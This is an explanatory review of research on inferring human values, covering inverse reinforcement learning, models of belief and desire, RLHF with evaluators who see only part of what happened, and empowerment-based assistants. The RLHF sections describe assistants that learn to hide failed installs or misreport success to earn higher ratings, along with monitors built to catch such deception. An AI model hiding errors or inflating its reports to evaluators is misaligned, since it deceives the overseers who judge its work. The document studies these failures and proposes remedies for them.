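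The model that used only motion cues needed no mental states. It applied rules such as "someone who moves towards a thing wants it", with weights fitted to people's answers. It predicted the belief ratings as well as the full model did, so those ratings alone are no reason to prefer a model of the mind. But it did worst on desires, and its weights had to be refitted for the second experiment, whereas the full model used the same principles in both.

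These figures measure agreement with human judgement rather than accuracy, because the student was a triangle on a map and had no real desires to infer. The researchers also left out five of their 78 scenarios because the triangle's path made no sense for a rational agent, and a value learner would most need help interpreting such behaviour. The study is good evidence that people infer beliefs and desires jointly, but it doesn't show that their inferences are right.

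It also doesn't show that people have a separate variable in their heads for each term in the equation. Baker and colleagues say their model describes what people compute, not how. They suggest that a neural network might learn to produce quick approximate answers, in which case the representations of belief would be learned rather than built in.

### How much of a mind is in the model?

In *Theory of mind as inverse reinforcement learning*, Jara-Ettinger proposes that theory of mind is inverse reinforcement learning. On this view, a person's beliefs are their model of the world, their desires are their reward function, and understanding the person means inferring both from their actions.

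He also points out that the match is poor in how these models represent a belief, which is usually as a probability for every possible state of the world. To consider whether Ana knows that the jar is empty, the learner has to specify everything else she believes, including whether she knows the speed of sound. People seem to avoid this by assuming that others share most of their beliefs and thinking only about the differences that matter. This is close to Gordon's version of simulation, in which we predict what a mistaken person will do by leaving out the facts they don't know. The same shortcut would also save a robot a lot of computation.

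Desires have more structure than a reward function shows. Ana may like coffee only after breakfast, or like it with sugar but want neither on its own. A reward function can assign a number to each of these situations, but it doesn't show why the numbers differ, so it gives little help in predicting what she would want in a new situation. Researchers also disagree about what the reward function represents. Jara-Ettinger notes that different studies have treated it as a person's goals, desires, or intentions in a particular context.

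So treating the reward as the desire is a modelling choice. The two-box example requires only a simple model of Ana's mind, with one variable for what she wants and another for where she thinks it is. A robot could set the second variable using only a table of who last saw what and where, based on Apperly and Butterfill's account of infants.

### One policy, many minds

So far the learner has assumed that Ana is roughly rational. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what the learner could infer without this assumption.

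"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" uses the word "planner" for whatever turns a person's reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, along with their biases, forgetfulness and false beliefs. A planner and a reward function fit a person if together they produce that person's policy.

Their first theorem is that every reward function fits every policy, given a suitable planner. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the policy in question, so any reward function fits.

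Suppose Ana always opens the box where she last saw the apple. At least four combinations of what she wants and how she chooses predict exactly this behaviour. She might want the apple and be good at getting what she wants. She might not care about apples but find opening that box rewarding in itself. She might hate opening it but be perfectly anti-rational, so that she always does what she likes least. Or she might open it out of habit, regardless of what she wants.

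Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner already knows what the person would do in every state, so further observation cannot separate the competing explanations of the person's behavior. This problem is worse than the ambiguity about rewards in ordinary IRL, which a learner can reduce by watching a rational person in new environments.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the anti-rational Ana. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function. Any pair that fits Ana must contain enough information to reproduce her policy, so no pair can be much shorter than the policy itself. The rational and anti-rational pairs are among the simplest that fit because they contain little more than the policy. In the rational pair, the reward function rewards whatever Ana does, and the planner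 chooses the action with the highest reward. In the anti-rational pair, the reward function penalizes whatever she does, and the planner chooses the action with the lowest reward, which adds only two minus signs to the program.

Sensible explanations of Ana's behavior also have rivals that differ only by minus signs. If a planner and reward function fit her behavior, they still fit when both are reversed, and the description is only slightly longer. Preferring simpler explanations therefore isn't enough even to determine whether she wants apples or wants to avoid them.

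Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the strange pairs are simple, but only argue that the true pair is more complicated. Their argument, which seems plausible, is that an accurate account of human biases would have to include a lot of detail, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Even if they were wrong, the true pair and its reversal would be almost equally simple.

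The proof also depends on the programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the true pair can be written as a single letter. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable, which is fair because nobody could design one without already knowing the pair.

Evidence beyond behaviour might help. For example, a brain scan might show that Ana's choices depend on an internal signal that rises when she expects an apple, which would count against pure habit. But calling that signal wanting rather than dreading would still require an assumption about what wanting does. Another suggestion is that many biases are in fact good ways to use a limited brain in the environments where humans evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that assuming this would recover people's goals only if those goals roughly matched what evolution selected for, and they don't.

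### What kind of assumption is missing?

The theorem shows that a machine cannot infer people's values from their behaviour without assumptions about how the two are connected. People can judge what others want, so they must be using some such assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, because they include views about what counts as a mistake. People often share these views, but not always. When Slovic and Tversky (1974) asked about a puzzle involving choices between gambles, people disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

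The missing assumption could be a model of beliefs and desires, though that may not be the only one that would work. Under such a model, people do what best serves their desires given their beliefs, and their beliefs come from what they have seen. The constraint on beliefs is essential because a learner that may attribute any belief to Ana can make any desire fit her behavior, which is the same problem the theorem identifies.

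But other assumptions would also work. A learner could assume that people finish the food they want and leave the food they don't. When Ana opens the left box, ignores the biscuit and eats the apple from the right one, this learner correctly concludes that she wanted the apple, without having a variable for what she believed. A designer could instead assume that people usually mean what they say, or that they act to be understood, as in assistance games, where a person and a machine share a reward function that only the person knows. These are all human models in the broad sense, because they describe how wants lead to behaviour, but not all of them represent beliefs.

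A defender of belief-desire models could reply that these assumptions hold only when people know what they are doing. What Ana eats shows what she wants only if she knows what she is eating, and a vegetarian may finish her lentil soup without knowing that it contains ham. This objection is correct, and it limits what such a learner can infer. Still, the designer can work out in advance where people are well informed and use the assumptions only there, so the machine itself need not represent anyone's beliefs. The theorem shows that value learning needs a model of the human, but it does not specify what that model must contain.

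### Learning people's mistakes from data

If the trouble is that nobody knows people's biases in enough detail, perhaps a machine could learn them. Armstrong and Mindermann describe two attempts.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman gave the learner a short list of failings, such as planning only a few steps ahead or giving too much weight to the present, and had it infer a person's preferences and failings together. If Ana puts off her tax return every day until the deadline, a learner that assumes she is rational will infer from each delay that she doesn't care about it. A learner that allows for procrastination can also consider that she cares a great deal. But people have many failings, and the list has to include the right one.

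Shah and colleagues went further and had a neural network learn the planner itself. To get around the theorem, they tried two assumptions. The first was that the person is close to Boltzmann-rational, so the network starts by modelling a Boltzmann-rational planner and adapts to the person's systematic errors. The second was that the learner has examples of behaviour whose reward function is already known. If Ana is known to want to win a game, the robot can observe her mistakes and predict similar ones elsewhere.

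Their design represents Ana's desires separately, as a reward function, but her beliefs are somewhere inside the learned planner, mixed with her biases and habits. If her errors about the boxes are regular enough, the planner could learn to predict them without a variable for where she thinks the apple is. But it would need examples in which someone moved things while she wasn't looking, and inputs that record what she saw.

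Other researchers keep beliefs separate. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites several methods that infer what people think their actions will do, including one from Reddy, Dragan and Levine's *Where do you think you're going?*.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) considers people who are still finding out what they like. Someone new to film might try many genres before discovering that they like thrillers, and a recommendation system that assumed their early choices reflected their taste would misjudge it. Earlier methods for learning people's errors assumed that those errors don't change over time.

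Whether the learner needs a model of the person's mind depends largely on what it assumes about the person's progress. Suppose it assumes only that the person's average loss from not choosing the best option shrinks towards zero. In the simplest case, where the same choice comes up repeatedly, the learner needs no such model. It can treat the person's latest choice as the best one, and over the whole period it will lose at most about one unit of reward more than the person does.

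But Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, on this assumption alone, no method is guaranteed to learn how much the person values each option. Someone who soon settles on thrillers reveals little about whether they prefer comedies to westerns. The learner can recover these values from how often the person chooses each option if it makes stronger assumptions about how they think, namely that they are Boltzmann-rational and that their estimates of what they like become accurate.

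Both guarantees require people to get over their mistakes. Ana never would if her flatmate swapped the boxes every day.

### When the human model is wrong

Every human model is wrong somewhere, so it matters which errors do harm. Skalse and Abate (2022) compared the standard models in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They found that a learner tolerates no error in the assumption of perfect rationality, but many errors in the assumption of Boltzmann-rationality.

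A learner with the wrong value for β will still rank Ana's options the same way. Only β multiplied by the reward affects how people choose, so a learner that thinks Ana is half as reliable as she really is will infer rewards twice as large.

Skalse and Abate's *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives exact conditions for when a wrong model is good enough. The Boltzmann model leads to a reward function with the correct optimal policies if people take every action sometimes but, in each state, take the truly best one most often. This allows for many kinds of carelessness that fit no formula. But Ana does not meet the condition when she comes home to the swapped boxes, because she usually opens the wrong one.

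None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong probabilities for the outcomes of actions. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) extends this result to a very wide class of models and to arbitrarily small errors.

A small error in probabilities can cause a large error in expected value. Suppose an action leads to one of two outcomes, each with a probability of 50%. Rewards of 1 and 1 give it an expected value of 1, and so do rewards of 100 and −98, so an observer cannot tell the two pairs apart from behaviour. If the true probabilities are 51% and 49%, the first pair is still worth 1, but the second is worth almost 3. Larger numbers can make the difference arbitrarily large.

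People plan with the probabilities they believe in, so a learner that uses the true probabilities will model a person's planning incorrectly whenever that person is mistaken about what an action does. The standard models leave out these beliefs and are therefore least robust to this kind of error.

However, the result describes the worst case. A learner limited to modest rewards would never infer 100 and −98. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more encouraging guarantee for a method that limits the size of rewards and learns from demonstrations in several environments. If the demonstrator is slightly mistaken about the objective, the learned reward function transfers to new environments about as well as the demonstrator's own, apart from error due to limited data.

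Adding a variable for beliefs doesn't remove the danger either. If Ana's flatmate had messaged her about the swap, her opening the left box would probably mean that she wanted the biscuit. A learner that missed the message and still assigned 90% probability to the outdated belief would be fairly confident that she wanted the apple. To model beliefs well, a machine needs good evidence about what people have seen and heard, and a household robot will often lack it.

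But the guarantee for slightly mistaken demonstrators would not have helped with the boxes, because it requires that some reward function close to the true one explains what the person did. Ana opens the wrong box because of the swap. If we assume she knows where everything is, the reward function that best explains her choice is the opposite of her own.

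## What if the person giving feedback believes something false?

False beliefs distort what people say as well as what they do. The customer who doesn't eat meat might give the lentil soup five stars because she doesn't know it contains ham. A learner that knows the recipe and takes her rating at face value will conclude that she likes ham. Developers of language models face the same problem, because they train on ratings from people who often see only part of what a model did.

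### Learning from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual way to train on people's choices between two answers. It fits a reward function to an evaluator's choices, then trains a policy to maximize that reward.

Researchers usually assume that the evaluator is Boltzmann-rational, as in IRL, but apply the assumption to whole sequences of events. The return G of a sequence is the total reward over all its steps. The probability that the evaluator prefers sequence A to sequence B is then

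P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β (G(A) − G(B))))

As before, β controls how reliably she picks the better option. Under these assumptions, each probability corresponds to exactly one difference in return, so with enough comparisons the learner can work out every return, up to a constant added to all of them. The constant doesn't affect which policy is best, so the learner can find the best policy from comparisons alone.

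Standard methods for learning from human feedback include the assumption that the evaluator sees everything relevant. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early failure in which evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but looked as though it was holding it, so the evaluators rewarded it. Today's assistants search the web, edit files and run programs, and few evaluators have time to check every step.

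### Scoring what seems to have happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out what RLHF learns from an evaluator who sees only part of what happened. In the paper's model, she forms a belief about the rest and judges each sequence by its expected return under that belief. A standard learner ignores her belief and treats her judgement as a judgement of what really happened. This is the same mistake made by the learner that assumed Ana knew what was in the two boxes.

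Suppose an assistant installs software and an evaluator reads the log. A clean install is worth 10, a failure with its error shown is worth 0, and a failure with its error hidden is worth −2, because someone will later waste time finding out what went wrong. When the evaluator sees no error, she thinks there is an 80% chance that the install is clean and a 20% chance of a hidden failure, so she gives it a score of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−2) = 7.6.

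| What happened | What the evaluator sees | True return | Her score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean install | No error | 10 | 7.6 |
| Failure, error shown | An error | 0 | 0 |
| Failure, error hidden | No error | −2 | 7.6 |

The learner assigns a hidden failure the same value as a clean install, and a much higher value than a visible failure. If half of all installs fail, an assistant that shows its errors has an average true return of 5, and one that hides them has 4. But the assistant that shows its errors has an average score of only 3.8, compared with 7.6 for the one that hides them, so training favours hiding errors.

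A little more suspicion would not help the evaluator. If her confidence in a clean install is q, she scores an empty log at 12q − 2, which is above 0 whenever q is above 1/6. Knowing how each assistant behaves would help. She would then give an empty log 10 if it came from the honest assistant and 4 if it came from the other, and both average scores would be correct. Lang and colleagues prove that the average scores are correct in general for an evaluator who knows the policy and reasons perfectly, but they call this case unrealistic.

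### Hiding failures and proving successes

Lang and colleagues define two ways a policy can go wrong. One is deceptive inflation, in which the policy makes the evaluator overestimate returns by more on average than the truly best policy does, and also gets a higher average score. The assistant that hides errors does both. It raises the average overestimate from 0 to 4.8, because half of its installs are hidden failures that the evaluator overrates by 9.6.

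The other failure is overjustification, in which a policy earns a lower true return than an alternative but makes the evaluator underestimate that return by less. Suppose installs never fail, and the assistant can print a long log that proves the install worked. Reading the log reduces the true return by 1, to 9, and the evaluator scores it at 9 because she is now certain of the result. A short log has a true return of 10, but she would score it at only 7.6, so training favours the long log. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, which leaves no time to plan the next steps.

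Their main theorem says that these are the only two ways to go wrong, provided that the same events always look the same to the evaluator. If the policy with the highest score is not truly the best, and the best policy does not get the highest score, then the winning policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof rests on a simple identity:

average score = average true return + average overestimate − average underestimate

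The winning policy has a higher score than the best policy but a lower true return. This can happen only if the evaluator overestimates the winning policy more than the best one, or underestimates it less.

The theorem doesn't require the assistant to know what the evaluator thinks, although the word "deceptive" may suggest such knowledge. An assistant can learn to hide errors simply because hiding them led to higher scores, so it can exploit a false belief without representing anyone's beliefs. Wen and colleagues (2024) found that language models can mislead people who lack the time or skill to check the models' answers and programs.

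### Taking the evaluator's belief into account

Suppose the learner knows that an empty log makes the evaluator 80% sure of a clean install. It can then treat her score of 7.6 as an average of two unknown returns:

0.8 × (clean install) + 0.2 × (hidden failure) = 7.6

This is one equation with two unknowns. The true values, 10 for a clean install and −2 for a hidden failure, satisfy it, but so do 7 and 10. An assistant trained on the second pair would do best by breaking installs on purpose and hiding the errors. More comparisons of the same kind would not help, because they would only measure the 7.6 more precisely.

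Now suppose the evaluator sometimes opens the program and sees it working. She is then certain that the install is clean and scores it 10. The learner can put this score into the equation and find that a hidden failure is worth −2, although she never knowingly saw one.

Lang and colleagues use the term "ambiguity" for what remains undetermined when the learner knows exactly how the evaluator forms her beliefs and has unlimited feedback. The ambiguity consists of all the changes to the returns that would leave every one of her expected scores the same. In the example, one such change adds 1 to the return for a clean install and subtracts 4 from the return for a hidden failure. Once the evaluator has seen a working program, this change is no longer part of the ambiguity, because it would change her score for the working program.

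The changes must also be ones that some reward function could produce. This constraint can remove ambiguity even when the evaluator is never certain about some events. Returns are sums of rewards for individual steps, so sequences she sees clearly can reveal the value of steps that also occur in sequences she does not see clearly.

The learner is unlikely to know her belief exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that if there is no ambiguity, small enough errors in the assumed belief cause only limited errors in the returns, but that limit can be high. If the learner in the example assumes that she is 75% sure, not 80%, it will calculate that a hidden failure is worth 0.4, slightly better than a visible one. This error of five percentage points restores the incentive to hide failures, because the learner has to infer the value of something she considers unlikely from its small effect on her score.

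### Four small experiments

Lang and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated evaluator whose beliefs they specified. In two settings, an assistant had installed a graphics driver and could then install CUDA, which lets programs use the graphics card. In the other two, it had installed Python and could then add NumPy, a library for numerical work. The standard learner modeled the evaluator as seeing everything, while the belief-aware learner used her actual beliefs.

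| Optional install | Evaluator's belief if the log doesn't mention it | Standard learner | Belief-aware learner | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, works 50% of the time | 50% that it failed and the assistant hid this | Install, hide errors | Install, hide errors | Install, show errors |
| CUDA, works 10% of the time | 90% that it failed and the assistant hid this | Install, show errors | Skip it | Skip it |
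| NumPy, works 50% of the time | 90% that it installed quietly | Skip it | Install, short log | Install, short log |
| NumPy, works 50% of the time | 10% that it installed quietly | Install, long log | Install, short log | Install, short log |

The standard learner never found the best policy, while the belief-aware learner found it in three of the four settings. In the second setting, the evaluator was so suspicious that the standard learner attempted an install that would probably fail, to show that it was not hiding anything.

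In the first setting, the belief-aware learner failed because of ambiguity. A successful CUDA install looks the same whether or not the assistant arranged to hide errors, so the learner can infer only an average of the two returns from the feedback. The second setting was also ambiguous, and Lang and colleagues attribute the learner's success there to luck. The theory guarantees only the two NumPy results. The experiments show that modelling beliefs can correct the error when the model is right, but they can't show how well it would work with real evaluators, whose beliefs nobody specifies in advance.

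### Beliefs about features

The theory also requires the evaluator to assign a probability to every possible sequence of events, which nobody does when reading a thousand-line log. Lang and Forré, one of whom led the earlier work, assume that people think in terms of features, such as whether some code is simple or has a security hole. A belief is a list of how strongly each feature seems to be present. The evaluator's score is the sum of these strengths, each multiplied by how much she values the feature.

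In one of their examples, a child called Alice rates four stories −3, 1, 0 and 4. The learner knows that children care about rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons, and how much of each Alice perceives in each story. Solving four equations with four unknowns gives these features the values −2, 2, 1 and −1, so she likes stories that jump about in time and are a little scary, but dislikes rule-breaking and moral lessons. The learner can now predict what she would think of a story she hasn't heard.

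This works because Alice's beliefs vary enough from story to story. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if feedback that fits it leaves no ambiguity about the true returns. The model is incomplete in another example, where an evaluator rates four pieces of code and misses a security hole in one. She believes none of the code has a hole, so her ratings contain no information about how she feels about holes, and a reward function that favours them fits her feedback perfectly. Adding a piece of code with a hole that she notices solves the problem, even if she still misses the other one. So evaluators can make mistakes, as long as they sometimes recognise each kind of problem and the learner's belief model is right about when they don't.

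The learner still needs a list of the evaluator's features, which nobody has. Lang and Forré therefore ask what a substitute model would need. In their terms, one model covers another if it can express every combination of true returns and feedback that the other can. Suppose Alice thinks about scariness, but the learner's model has features only for monsters, darkness and screaming. The model can cover hers if some weighted sum of these three matches both how scary each story is and how scary she takes it to be. The learner doesn't need to know the weights, or even that Alice has a concept of scariness. If a covering model is also complete, the learner can infer the right returns from her feedback.

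A covering model is always at least as ambiguous as the true one, because it may distinguish things that the person does not. In another example, an evaluator watches a hand press a button on a small grid and doesn't care whether the scene is mirrored. A model that allows mirror-image scenes to have different values covers the true model but leaves ambiguity. Adding the assumption that mirror images have the same value removes that ambiguity. A flexible model therefore needs either more varied feedback or more assumptions about what people care about.

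### Borrowing a model's own features

Lang and Forré suggest taking the list of features from the internal activity of a foundation model, a large model (such as a language model) trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. They cite evidence that many human concepts correspond to weighted sums of this activity, which is the relation that covering requires.

First, the foundation model reads what the evaluator saw, and the learner finds the weights on the foundation model's internal features that best predict her feedback. Then the model reads the full record of what happened, and the learner scores it with the same weights. In the installation example, the learner would find the weights using the log and apply them to a record that includes the hidden error.

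When the evaluator's only problem is missing information, this is a small change to ordinary RLHF. The same foundation model can do both jobs, and while the learner is fitting the weights, developers only need to limit the model's input to what the evaluator saw. This is the same shortcut as in Gordon's account of simulation. Developers account for the evaluator's belief by choosing what to show the model, without using a variable to represent it.

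The problem is harder when the person giving feedback sees everything but misunderstands it, as when she reads the code and misses a flaw. The model then has to misread the code as she does. Lang and Forré suggest asking the model to think like a typical human evaluator, training it further to do so, or using an earlier, less capable version. They call this the most speculative part of their proposal. A model asked to imitate someone may produce that person's answers while its internal activity still reflects the truth, and the learner would then fit its weights to beliefs the person doesn't hold. They did no experiments, so their paper doesn't show how often this would happen.

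If the proposal worked, designers would not have to write down evaluators' beliefs or concepts. This considerably weakens the case for built-in representations of belief. The learner must still interpret feedback in light of what the evaluator thought was happening, but only while it is learning her values. Afterwards it scores events as they really are, so the finished assistant may not need to represent any evaluator's beliefs.

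### Showing people more

Developers could instead try to make the evaluator's beliefs true. If she could see every error, ordinary RLHF would learn the right returns, and nobody would have to model her beliefs.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests a way to handle false beliefs about the future. People usually rate a shopping assistant at the end of the conversation, before they know whether the product suits them, so the assistant can earn a good rating by raising false hopes. In *RLHS*, a language model simulates what the customer would do next and how it would turn out, and the evaluator sees the simulation before rating the assistant. The assistant's answer does not affect the simulated facts about the product, so the assistant gains nothing by misdescribing it.

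In a test of the finished assistants, 200 people shopped for items that had to meet a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. Buying nothing scored 0 and buying an unsuitable item scored −1. A suitable item scored up to 1, depending on how close its price was to the cheapest suitable one. People who used the assistant trained on immediate ratings averaged −0.16, worse than if they had bought nothing. Those who used the assistant trained on simulated outcomes averaged 0.43. In the first group, 64% of buyers regretted their purchase, compared with 23% in the second. Yet before they learned how their purchases had turned out, the two groups were about equally satisfied, with average ratings of 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5.

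This evidence is stronger than any for belief modelling so far, because real people used the assistants. But the ratings used in training came from another language model. The task was also easy for this method, because a single fact usually determined whether a purchase was good, and the simulation had access to that fact. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of events would need more elaborate simulations. A security hole may do no harm for years, and if the simulation leaves it out, the evaluator will be as mistaken as before. The method also still requires some modelling of people, because it has to predict what the customer will do with the advice.

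Another option is to have a second system check the full record of what an agent did. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, object that belief states specified by hand don't transfer to open-ended tasks. They train a monitor to look for deception in that record, and penalise the agent when a separate verifier confirms the monitor's findings. This reduced deception in their tests on small language models, but it depends on the verifier being right often enough.

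The evaluator could also ask the assistant whether it hid any errors. But *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that when an agent's reward depends on giving the same answer as the evaluator, and she makes mistakes that the agent can learn to predict, a sufficiently capable agent will give her mistaken answer instead of the true one. An evaluator who trusts empty logs would reward "the install succeeded", so the assistant would learn to tell her that.

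Showing people more and modelling their beliefs work well together. In the installation example, the learner could work out the value of a hidden failure only because the evaluator had sometimes seen the program working. Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few expensive evaluations, in which people see everything, with many cheap ones in which they don't. The full evaluations would also help reveal what people tend to believe when they see less, which a belief model needs to get right.

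### When the want itself rests on a mistake

So far the evaluator has been wrong about what happened, but has known what she values. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) raises a harder case, in which someone wants to smoke only because they wrongly believe it hardly affects their health. Should an AI system help them get what they want, or what they would want if they knew the facts? A learner that models beliefs can distinguish the two, but it can't learn from the smoker's feedback which to serve. It can at least tell the smoker about the risk and see whether they still want to smoke.

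## Can a machine help people without inferring their goals?

The learners described so far are all designed to infer what someone wants. A robot could instead give people more control over what happens and let them choose. For example, it could detect that a locked door is in Ana's way without inferring where she is going.

The most developed version of this idea uses empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions influence what happens later. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005, and researchers have often used it to make machines explore. A robot meant to help someone tries to raise that person's empowerment instead of its own.

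### Two buttons and a locked door

Suppose Ana is in a hall with two buttons. The left one should take her to the kitchen and the right one to the garden, but both routes go through the same locked door. Whichever button she presses, she stays in the hall.

Empowerment is the mutual information between her action A and the later state S′, which is how much knowing her action reduces uncertainty about where she ends up:

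I(A; S′) = Σ P(a) P(s′ | a) log₂ [P(s′ | a) / P(s′)]

The sum runs over every action and every later state. While the door is locked, Ana is certain to be in the hall whichever button she presses, so the ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0, and she has 0 bits of empowerment. Once the robot unlocks the door, the left button always leads to the kitchen. If she presses each button half the time, the probability that she ends up in the kitchen is 50% before we know which button she pressed and 100% once we know it was the left. The ratio is 2 for each room, so she has 1 bit of empowerment. A robot that maximises her empowerment will unlock the door without knowing which room she wants.

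In the original definition, empowerment is the most information that any way of pressing the buttons could produce. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) instead uses effective empowerment, which is the information that the person's actual behaviour produces. A robot can estimate this from what it observes, without working out everything Ana could do. But this measure depends on her habits. If she presses the left button 90% of the time, unlocking the door gives her only 0.47 bits. If she always presses it, unlocking the door gives her none, even if she badly wants to get to the kitchen.

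### Learning how much a person's actions matter

The calculation is easy with two buttons, but most situations have far too many possible futures to list. Du and colleagues (2020) developed AvE, which simulates random futures and measures how widely their end states vary. Simulating futures becomes impractical in complicated environments, so Myers and colleagues developed Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR), which learns from experience.

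ESR trains neural networks to produce three lists of numbers. The first, φ(s, b, a), summarises the present state s together with the robot's action b and the person's action a. The second, φ′(s, b), leaves out the person's action. The third, ψ(s⁺), summarises a later state s⁺. Training is contrastive, meaning that the networks learn to give a high score to a present state paired with a later state that followed it, and a low score if the later state came from some other moment. To compute the score, ESR multiplies the present state's list by the later state's list, number by number, and adds up the results.

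After enough training, each score approximates the logarithm of how much likelier the later state is, given the present one, than it would be in general. Subtracting one score from the other leaves the effect of the person's action, which becomes the robot's reward:

reward = φ(s, b, a) · ψ(s⁺) − φ′(s, b) · ψ(s⁺) ≈ log [P(s⁺ | s, b, a) / P(s⁺ | s, b)]

This is the same kind of ratio as in the definition of empowerment. The approximation may be off by a constant, but that doesn't affect which policy is best.

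During training, the system records the person and the robot acting together, updates the networks using these records, and adjusts the robot's policy by reinforcement learning to earn more of the reward. It repeats these steps until the policy settles. Because the robot maximises the reward over time, it can learn to fetch a key now so that Ana has more control later. A version that considered only the next reward did far worse.

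Myers and colleagues first tested ESR on a small grid where a simulated person tries to reach a goal and the assistant can move blocks out of the way. With two blocks, ESR and AvE did about equally well in the end, though ESR learned more slowly. With five, seven or ten blocks, ESR earned much more reward than AvE, which did worse than an assistant that acted at random.

They then used Overcooked, a game in which two players cook together. The table gives the average reward when each assistant played with a simulated person. "Reward inference" is a form of IRL.

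| Kitchen layout | ESR | Reward inference | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

ESR did best in every layout, improving the reward by 21% to 40% over the random assistant. But the methods it was compared with were weak. Reward inference barely beat the random assistant in one layout and lost to it in the other two. So an assistant can be useful without a reward function for the person, but the experiment provides little evidence about how it would compare with one that inferred the person's goal well.

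Training rewarded the ESR assistant only for making the person's actions matter more. In one game, it waited for the person to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another, even though a different pot was nearly full. An observer might say it had understood which dish the person wanted to make.

### Writing what the programmer would have written anyway

If Ana always presses the left button, the robot might as well press it for her. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to a programming assistant. Much of what programmers type is predictable, so typing it gives them little influence over how the program turns out. If the assistant writes the predictable parts and then stops, the programmer gets to the next real decision sooner.

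The method, called Empower, needs only existing programs as training data. It cuts each program at a random point and has a language model estimate how likely the text after the cut was. It keeps the longest stretch from the cut whose combined probability stays above a threshold, about 80% in the simulated tests, and trains the assistant to write that stretch and then stop. For example, suppose the next four words have probabilities of 98%, 97%, 95% and 60%. The first three have a combined probability of about 90%, but the fourth would lower it to 54%, so the assistant learns to write only the first three.

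The unpredictability of a programmer's next words is a rough substitute for empowerment, because it is only an upper limit on how much they can influence the rest of the program. For example, an unpredictable joke in a comment would count as an important decision even if it had no effect on what follows.

Ellis and colleagues trained assistants on solutions to 4,138 programming problems and tested them on 554 others. A larger language model wrote the training solutions and simulated the programmer. They report that Empower raised the simulated programmer's success rate by an average of 192% over a fine-tuned baseline.

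The detailed results suggest a smaller average gain. The biggest improvement over a baseline trained to write the next 20 tokens (words or parts of words) was 191%, from 9.7% of problems solved to 28.2%. But across six pairings of an assistant with a simulated programmer, the gain over this baseline averaged about 107% and was as low as 31%. Some untrained assistants also did better than the fine-tuned ones. Against the best alternative in each pairing, Empower's gain ranged from 10% to 151%.

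Eighteen people also tried Empower and an untrained assistant limited to 20 tokens, without knowing which was which. Fourteen said they would rather use Empower. They accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% for the other assistant, and later deleted less of what they had accepted. Empower made fewer suggestions, and they were about half as long, so people may have preferred it because it interrupted them less. In the simulations, limiting an untrained assistant to 10 tokens often got more of its suggestions accepted, but the simulated programmer still solved fewer problems than with Empower.

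### Is there really no model of the person?

Neither method has a built-in representation of what a person wants or believes, but Empower does use a human model, a language model that estimates what a programmer will type next. This is a black-box model, which predicts actions from situations without variables for beliefs or desires. It may still have learned to represent what the programmer is trying to do, since this would help it predict the next line. The assistant is even instructed to "infer what the human wants" to write next. The absence of goals from the training objective therefore doesn't show that the trained system ignores them.

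ESR makes fewer assumptions about people, but we also need some reason to think that more empowerment will be good for them. Myers and colleagues prove a guarantee of this kind:

√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β / e) × average reward

Here e is about 2.718 and β is the rationality parameter from inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). The guarantee therefore assumes that the person has a reward function and is Boltzmann-rational, the same simple model of the mind that most IRL methods use. It also assumes that the person could eventually reach any state, that the robot looks far enough ahead, and that possible reward functions are spread evenly, so that no state is more likely to be desirable than another. The last assumption is unrealistic, because people are much more likely to want to be in a kitchen than in a broom cupboard.

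Even if all these assumptions hold, more empowerment guarantees only a higher minimum for the average reward, and the actual average could still fall. The average also covers everything the person might want, so the guarantee doesn't apply to what Ana wants today in particular.

The formal setting also excludes false beliefs. The person and the robot observe the same state, so Ana can't think the jar is full while the robot sees that it is empty. Myers and colleagues acknowledge that sharing one state is a limitation and plan to test ESR in environments where the person's state is only partly observable.

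Suppose the door is unlocked but Ana's flatmate has swapped the wires behind the buttons, so the left button now always leads to the garden and the right one to the kitchen. Her empowerment is still 1 bit, because each button still leads to a different place. But Ana doesn't know about the swap, so when she wants coffee she presses the left button and ends up in the garden. Telling her about the wires would help her a great deal, but it would not raise her empowerment, so the robot has no reason to tell her.

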